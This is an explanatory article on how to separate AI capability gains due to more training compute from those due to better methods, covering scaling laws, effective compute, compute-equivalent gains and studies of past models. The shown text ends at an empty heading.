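# How to tell whether an AI capability gain came from more compute or from a better method

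## What is the difference between scaling a method and changing it?

Developers can raise an AI model's score by scaling, which usually means using a larger network, more data and more computing power, or by finding a better method of building the model. They mostly do both at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Over the same period, researchers kept changing network designs and training procedures. So when a new model beats an old one, the score alone does not show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from method.

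Gains that come from spending slow down when spending does. A better method lets anyone who learns it reach a given level of capability at lower cost, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that a laboratory's rivals could then catch up soon after a breakthrough.

### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts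 tasks and the algorithm makes whatever led to success more likely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate for pretraining. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations for a network with N parameters. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, so each token costs about 6N operations, and a run over D tokens costs

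C ≈ 6ND.

Training a network of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The finished model uses more compute each time it answers a question. This inference compute is counted separately from training compute.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text that it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. Many researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the network were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common measure for AI developers. It does not capture the effects of post-training because, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*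 (Kaplan, 2026) notes, the loss of the raw pretrained model does not depend on reinforcement learning. For finished models, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions on which a higher score is better.

### A scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as resources grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula on which most later work builds:

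L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

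Hoffmann and colleagues' published values were somewhat inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published plot and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. The published fit implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their largest model. The corrected fit implies about 20, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

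With these values, the loss for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is unavoidable and 0.16 comes from the two penalties together. If a developer keeps the same method but multiplies the compute budget by ten, dividing it optimally between parameters and tokens, the penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), or roughly C^(−0.18). That reduces them by about a third, and the loss falls to 1.92. Another tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining penalties. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

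The formula summarizes past runs and gets less reliable outside their range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original experiments well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions of large runs from small ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

### Moving along a curve and changing the curve

A method here means the architecture (the network's design), the training procedure and the data preparation, which together determine what score a model gets from given resources. A scaling curve shows how the score changes with resources when the method is fixed. Adding compute moves a model along its curve, while changing the method moves it to a different one.

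The rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens is also part of the method. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into model size, so that with ten times the compute, a network would be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, by using the same compute to train a network a quarter of the size on more than four times as many tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. Since the compute was equal, the gain came from the method, but not all of it came from the new split, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and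 a slightly different mix of data.

Holding a method fixed takes more than leaving the code unchanged, because some settings have to suit the length of the training run. One is the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the model are at each stage. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length throughout. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the advice to favour larger models. Developers may also choose not to make the best use of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers who train a small network on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it costs less to run. Such a model looks like the product of a worse method if it is judged by training compute alone.

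A curve of score against training compute can change in several ways. The score is on the vertical axis and compute is on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase.

A parallel shift moves the whole curve to the left because the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If it halves the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP, it also halves it at 10^25. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found this pattern across several domains, where better architectures and optimisers lowered the error by a constant factor but did not change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a modern transformer with a version that lacked several improvements made after 2017.

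A method with a steeper slope saves a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network works on each token), which might save a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Such a method can do worse than the old one in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced, which processes text one token at a time. In their small training runs, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss target and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

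The remaining possibility is a higher ceiling. Some scores level off however much compute goes in, and a new method may level off higher up. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), describe reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve, which in slightly changed notation is

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k).

Here R is the score, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 the score at the start and R_max the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how abruptly the score rises. Khatri and colleagues show that a method can improve quickly but level off early and be overtaken by a slower one, so they advise developers to raise the ceiling before working on speed. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that the plateau typically appears late, far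 beyond what most training runs with limited compute can reach. Before that point, two methods with different ceilings may look alike, or the one with the lower ceiling may look better.

### Effective compute

Researchers often fold method and compute into a single number. If a new method needs a third of the compute that the old one needed for the same score, then 10^24 FLOP spent with the new method do the work of 3 × 10^24 spent with the old. The larger figure is the effective compute: actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over some reference method. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes the idea as

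score = F(g × C),

or rather an equivalent of it with other letters, where g is the efficiency multiplier and F turns effective compute into a result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to each part of the scaling law. If an innovation makes every parameter worth two old ones and every token worth three, effective compute rises sixfold, because compute is proportional to the product of the two.

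Using a single multiplier, g, is convenient but strictly correct only for a parallel shift. When the slope changes, g depends on C, so one method has many multipliers. When the ceiling rises, g may not exist. If the old method can never get past 60%, no amount of compute makes it equal to a new method that scores 65%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual practice to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. It concludes that the single-multiplier model is misspecified because much of the progress in AI has favoured large training runs.

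Past data may not show which kind of change took place. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which the exponents could vary, in some cases over time. These models predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred model, which allowed only shifts.

### Why two scores are not enough

In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and it scores 50 on a 100-point test. A year later, the developer trains another model with 10^25 FLOP and a new method, and it scores 70. How much of the 20-point gain came from the method?

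Suppose an old method scores 50, and a new method using ten times as much compute scores 70. If the old method gains 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, it would have scored 65 with the larger amount, so the new method added 5 points. To gain those 5 points, the old method would have needed about 2.2 times as much compute again (10^(5/15)). If the old method gains only 5 points per tenfold increase, it would have scored 55, so the new method added 15 points, and matching it would have taken another 1,000 times as much compute (10^(15/5)). Both assumptions fit the two observed scores exactly, so the scores can't show which is right, even though the resulting estimates of how much compute the new method saves differ by a factor of several hundred.

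We need the score the old method would get on the new compute budget to separate the two effects. A company that has kept the scaling curve of last year's method can read this score off the curve. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their efficiency gains this way, and researchers call the result a compute-equivalent gain. Outsiders usually have only the finished models.

Even this third number may not settle the division. Suppose that the developer fills in the whole table:

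| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 60 |
| New method | 52 | 70 |

In this example, the old method scores 50 on the small budget and 60 on the large one, while the new method scores 52 and 70. If compute is increased first, compute adds 10 points and the method adds 10. If the method is changed first, the method adds 2 and compute adds 18. Both accounts are arithmetically correct. The new method gains more from added compute, so 8 of the 20 points appear only when the new method and the larger budget are combined, and attributing those points to either one is a matter of convention. If the new method had scored 60 on the small budget, the curves would have been parallel and both orders would have given 10 and 10.

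### Two senses of "mechanism"

The word "mechanism" can refer to the method, which people choose, or to the procedure that a trained network uses internally to solve a task, which nobody chooses directly. Suppose researchers train a small network to add numbers. After a short run, it may have memorised the answers to the sums it was trained on. After a longer run with the same method, it may add digit by digit and carry. The learned procedure would then have changed without any change in the method. Conversely, a better optimiser can bring a network to the same procedure with half the compute.

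To show that a better method produced a gain, researchers compare scores at equal resources, as with Gopher and Chinchilla. They can do this without examining the inside of the network. To show that the learned procedure has changed, they have to test the network on cases where the possible procedures would give different answers, such as sums longer than any in its training data, or alter its internal activity and observe how the answers change. A sudden jump in the score, of the kind researchers have called an emergent ability, does not by itself establish either a better method or a changed procedure. A smooth rise does not rule out a changed procedure, since the change may happen gradually or on some problems before others.

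## How is progress measured when resources are held fixed?

Dividing a score by the compute used does not properly adjust for a larger compute budget, because returns diminish. In the earlier example, the old method scores 50 with 10^24 FLOP and 60 with 10^25, while the new one scores 52 and 70. The old method therefore scores 50 points per 10^24 FLOP in the small run and 6 in the large one, although the method is the same. The new method does better on both budgets, but its large run yields only 7 points per 10^24 FLOP, which makes it look far worse than the old method's small run. By this measure, almost any method looks worse when a developer uses more compute.

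Researchers can fix the compute and compare the methods' scores, or fix the score and compare the compute each method needs to reach it. For example, with 10^25 FLOP, the old method scores 60 and the new one scores 70. If the new method's score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, it needs only about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to score 60, so the old method needs 3.6 times as much compute for that score. On a plot of score against compute, with compute on a log scale, the 10 points are the vertical gap between the two methods' curves and the factor of 3.6 is the horizontal gap.

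The vertical gap is hard to interpret because the significance of a one-point gain depends on where it falls on the scale. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly all the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half. The horizontal gap is a ratio of compute, so researchers can express gains on different tests in the same unit.

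### Old programs on new machines

Computer scientists had to separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains long before large language models, because computers got faster while programs improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

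Some of the evidence came from running successive programs on the same machine. Some programs for optimisation problems had roughly doubled in speed each year when run on modern hardware. In other areas, Grace had to estimate how much of the progress faster computers could explain and credit the rest to software. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The estimates for chess were very noisy, though consistent with hardware and software each contributing about half, and any error in hardware's share becomes an error in software's share. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from hardware. Grace also warns that the problems people report on may be the ones where progress has been fast, so many of these estimates are probably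 optimistic.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, avoided the subtraction by running old programs on a new machine and new programs on an old one. The programs were SAT solvers, which try to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. On average, they solved these shares of the problems:

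| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new computer, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The new computer alone added 13.7 points and the new solvers alone added 20.5, but the two together added 69.2. About half the total gain therefore appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer.

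This may be partly because programmers tune solvers to the computers of their time. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Siege, a solver from 2003, solved 93 on the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so two decades of better hardware barely helped it. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers can solve it, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer tie at 124.

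### Matching AlexNet

For neural networks, training an old design with a new compute budget is equivalent to running an old program on a new machine. This can take as much compute as training the new model. Hernandez and Brown used a less demanding method, measuring how little compute a new design needs to match an old score.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) compared how much compute different image classifiers needed in training to reach the same accuracy. The baseline was AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. The researchers trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, needed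 44 times less compute than AlexNet. On average, the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The factor of 44 is the product of two reductions. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. ShuffleNet v2, an earlier design with a total gain of 25, needed 4.5 times fewer passes and 5.5 times fewer operations per pass.

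Details of the set-up changed the result a lot. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later models, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold without much effect on their final accuracy. The choice of target mattered less than they had feared. For the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, the compute needed fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months. Progress was faster on other tasks, such as machine translation, where they found a 61-fold reduction in three years.

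A more basic limitation is that this kind of measurement can begin only once some system has reached the target. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, so the 44-fold gain leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed. Hernandez and Brown think this omission could be large. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

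### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques that developers add to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, with scores in different units. More training compute raises scores on most benchmarks, so the paper uses training compute as a common unit.

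Their calculation starts with a model trained on compute C, which gets a score p without the technique. They then take the score p* that a model trained on the same compute gets with the technique. Next, they estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C.

All the models should make the best use of their training compute, so that C is the least compute that gives a score of p. The definition involves comparing both scores at the same compute, where the technique raises the score from p to p*, and compute at the same score, where C′ is compared with C.

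Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and often could establish only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a search engine and a calendar, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Extra training compute tends to help with most tasks, whereas many added techniques help with only a few, so this result doesn't mean that tools made the model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human examples and preferences, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

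Two existing models can also be compared at fixed compute if they happen to have used similar amounts. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same training compute, and the newer model does substantially better on MMLU. This is good evidence of a better method, if the method includes the data. The size of the improvement is much less certain. To express it as a reduction in compute, Epoch AI had to estimate how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute, using other GPT models that do not reason at length before answering. It estimated a gain of two- to fivefold a year, which compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

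A developer with its own scaling curve can measure the ratio more directly, but the result still depends on the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's pretraining method with those used for several open-weight models. Magic fitted a curve to its own training runs and used it to find how much compute its method would need to match each model's loss. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the method needed 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the factors were 47, 35 and 15 respectively. Mathematics therefore showed the largest advantage over DeepSeek's model but the smallest over Nvidia's.

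### Two gains from one pair of models

Davidson, the 2023 study's first author, returned to the measure in November 2026 with an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a better method in 2026. The company uses the 2025 method's scaling curve to calculate that matching the 2026 model with that method would have taken 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.3.

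Davidson then reduces the new method's compute to the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. This produces a weaker model, which the old method could match with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain is now a factor of 2.5.

The answers differ because the new method's advantage grows with the size of the training run. A test like Hernandez and Brown's, in which the new method only has to match the 2025 model, would therefore give a still smaller gain. If the advantage keeps changing at the rate that Davidson's two figures imply, the new method would need about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to match that model, a gain of about 2.1.

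| Model to match | New method needs | Old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 |
| The new method's model on the 2025 budget | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 |
| The 2025 model | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 |

All three figures are correct compute-equivalent gains, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to know how much compute it saved on the model it built should use 3.3. It should use 2.5 to find out what its research would have achieved if its compute budget had not grown. Davidson wants this second figure for forecasts in which AI improves AI software while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. A competitor that only wants to reproduce the 2025 model with less compute should use 2.1.

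The choice also affects how much credit the method gets. Effective compute, measured against the 2025 method, rose tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. One can split this into a threefold increase in actual compute and a 3.3-fold gain from the method. One can also credit the method with a 2.5-fold gain and the threefold increase in compute with a fourfold gain, because the new method makes better use of a large compute budget. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the method accounts for 52% of the progress in the first case and 40% in the second.

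Here the budget only tripled between the two models, so the discrepancy is modest. It could be much larger if someone tested an innovation after a thousandfold increase in compute and assumed it had been just as valuable when researchers discovered it.

### Which resource should go in the denominator?

All these ratios count training operations, but a developer also pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers. A method can save one of these and use more of another.

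An advantage of counting operations is that the result does not change with the price or speed of chips. Hernandez and Brown chose it partly because arithmetic, rather than memory or communication between chips, usually limited their own experiments. The count leaves out gains from less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster, and from keeping the chips busier. It can also understate the resources some methods need. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, point out that a mixture-of-experts model uses few operations per token, but its vast number of parameters requires a lot of memory and fast connections between chips.

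Measuring training time on identical hardware captures more of these effects. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, so making fuller use of the chips counts as progress. But the models have only about 124 million active parameters, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that the competition misses effects that depend on scale. Chip time is a weaker guide when the hardware differs. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours and Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, which suggests an 11-fold gain, but the two companies used different chips.

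The cost of training a model depends partly on things that have nothing to do with method. Hernandez and Brown describe the DawnBench contest, whose entrants reduced the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. The cost fell by a factor of 184, whereas Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell by a factor of 10. Cheaper cloud computing, better use of the chips, better hardware and better algorithms all contributed to the fall in cost.

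A method can also raise the cost of using a finished model. Prompting a model to reason step by step requires no training, and Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at more than 9 on many benchmarks, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive. Another method used a second model to rate 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submit the best. Its gain was over 26, at 200 times the original inference cost. Davidson and colleagues therefore listed the gain, the one-off training cost and the inference cost side by side. A 200-fold increase in inference cost may not matter to a developer who only wants to show that a model can do something, but it would matter to a company with millions of users.

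Some researchers track inference prices. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Price per token can be misleading if a newer model uses many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the cost of running a whole benchmark and finds that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. This includes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusting for falling hardware prices left a decline of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites that figure alongside an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or falls nearly threefold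 a year. The two figures are close, but one measures the cost of running models and the other the compute needed to train them, so neither confirms the other.

Data can be scarcer than compute. Magic estimates that matching its largest model with DeepSeek's method would cost over $100 million, and adds that this estimate ignores how much data exists. If there isn't enough suitable text, DeepSeek's method can't match that model's score even with more spending on chips.

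Compute can also go uncounted when it was used to produce training data. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That is a reduction of more than 30 times if only the small model's training is counted. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. The lower figure is appropriate for someone who already has the large model, but someone starting from nothing would have to count the large model's training too.

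The same goes for the experiments that lead to a new method. Epoch AI reports that many ideas look good in small training runs but not in large ones, so researchers need a lot of compute to find out which ones work. The final model's operation count doesn't include this compute. In Davidson's example, the new method saves 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the 2026 model. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments to find it, the net saving on that model would be only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could use the method on later models without repeating the experiments, so the experimental compute per model would fall. To judge how productive the research itself is, Davidson divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research resources. By this measure, a company can report the same threefold gain two years in a row while its research becomes less productive, if its research budget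 grew faster in the second year.

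## What do studies of past models say about the shares of compute and method?

Outsiders can rarely retrain an old model with a larger budget, but they can collect the scores, sizes and release dates of hundreds of past models and estimate how much of the improvement came from compute. Economists had already tried something similar with whole economies. In 1957, Robert Solow studied why output per hour of work in the United States had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow calculated that growth in capital explained about an eighth of the increase and attributed the rest to technical change. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual:

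growth of technology = growth of output − growth that the measured inputs explain.

The residual includes every cause of growth that the economist left out of the inputs, such as better education, and any errors in measuring those inputs. In studies of AI, it can include cleaner data, unrecorded compute, and training aimed at particular benchmarks.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, applies this approach to AI almost unchanged. It measures output by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate the effect of compute, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers kept the method nearly constant. A 1% increase in training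 compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

The contribution of better methods is estimated as what remains after accounting for compute, as an example with round numbers shows. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Achieving that through compute alone would have required about 14 times more training compute each year. If developers actually increased it fourfold, better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. The published estimate, from METR's data, is 3.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. A modest error in the estimated effect of compute would change the result a lot. If 1% more compute lengthened the time horizon by only 0.35%, the remaining factor in this example would be 7.4.

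### Adding time to a scaling law

Most studies instead start from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose that better methods make every parameter and every token worth more each year, at constant rates g_N and g_D. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e^(g_N t) old ones, and D tokens do the work of D × e^(g_D t). Putting these into the formula gives

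L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−a g_N t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−b g_D t).

Researchers then fit the constants to the losses of past models, given each model's size, training data and date. The fit shows how quickly loss falls as models grow and as time passes. Dividing the effect of time by the effect of size gives g_N, and the same division for data gives g_D. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, because compute is proportional to N × D. For example, if the value of a parameter doubles every 24 months and the value of a token every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

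The annual rate is a ratio, so it depends on the scaling exponents as much as on the trend over time. If the fitted effect of size is half the true effect, progress in method will look twice as fast as it is.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied a version of this model to image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They predicted accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, using each classifier at its originally published scale. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Nearly all the progress was in the use of compute, and the effect on the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

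Hernandez and Brown had found a slower rate, with the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halving every 16 months, and they found a similar rate for a higher accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the rate could vary by a factor of about ten depending on how hard the target is. Early designs can reach an easy target with some extra compute, but they may not reach a hard one with any realistic amount. Researchers can avoid choosing a single target by fitting all the models together, but they then have to assume a formula for how accuracy depends on compute.

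Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2024. They gathered over 400 models, of which 231, dating from 2012 to 2023, had complete enough information to use. They used losses measured on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

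In the version later published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues still estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months, but they give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, while the ends of the interval correspond to 64-fold and 1.5-fold reductions. The study is therefore much better evidence that methods improved than of how fast they did.

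### Dividing the gain between compute and method

You can't tell from an annual rate what share of a particular improvement came from method. In the earlier example of a 20-point gain, the method accounts for 10 points if compute is added first, but 2 if the method is added first.

Both studies settle this with Shapley values, a technique from cooperative game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Here compute gets (10 + 18)/2 = 14 points and the method gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so compute accounts for 70% of the gain and the method for 30%. With three factors there are six orders, and with four there are 24. The shares always add up to the whole gain, but the 8 points that need both the new method and the larger budget are still split equally by convention.

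Ho and colleagues attributed the improvement between models to four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently models used each. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5 to 40%. These ranges reflect differences between the pairs of models compared and are not margins of error. Better methods accounted for about 41% of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, 19% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, and 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2, released a year later.

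Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in the improvement of methods after the transformer appeared. They think method's share more likely fell because developers increased compute faster than before. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, method then accounts for a little over 40% of the growth in effective compute. They warn that no comparison in their data shows better methods reducing the compute needed by even 10,000 times. The 22,000 figure comes from compounding an annual rate over nine years, without accounting for the possibility that a method's advantage depends on the size of the training run.

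For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu found a larger share for method, between 25% and 71% depending on which two models they compared. The share was highest from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and lowest from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and larger model.

A more recent study found that compute had an even larger share among the best language models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, and its growth could account for the entire improvement in the top score. Below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.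 Method can therefore look much more important to someone who tracks the least compute needed for a fixed score than to someone who tracks the best model.

### A common scale for benchmarks

Studies of finished models face another difficulty. Most benchmarks last only a few years before the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so researchers cannot follow one benchmark for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses this approach. They assumed that the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

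score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If s is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models, or about seven benchmarks per model. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. This method can compare two models with no benchmark in common if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The public index uses larger units. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026.

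A single number cannot represent every skill. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But the scale uses no information about dates or compute, so researchers can compare it with both afterwards. Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes built with the same method, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

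The estimated yearly saving depended heavily on which Llama generation k came from. It was fourfold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. Including the uncertainty within each family, the estimates ranged from 1 to 50. The researchers found Llama 3.1's result suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

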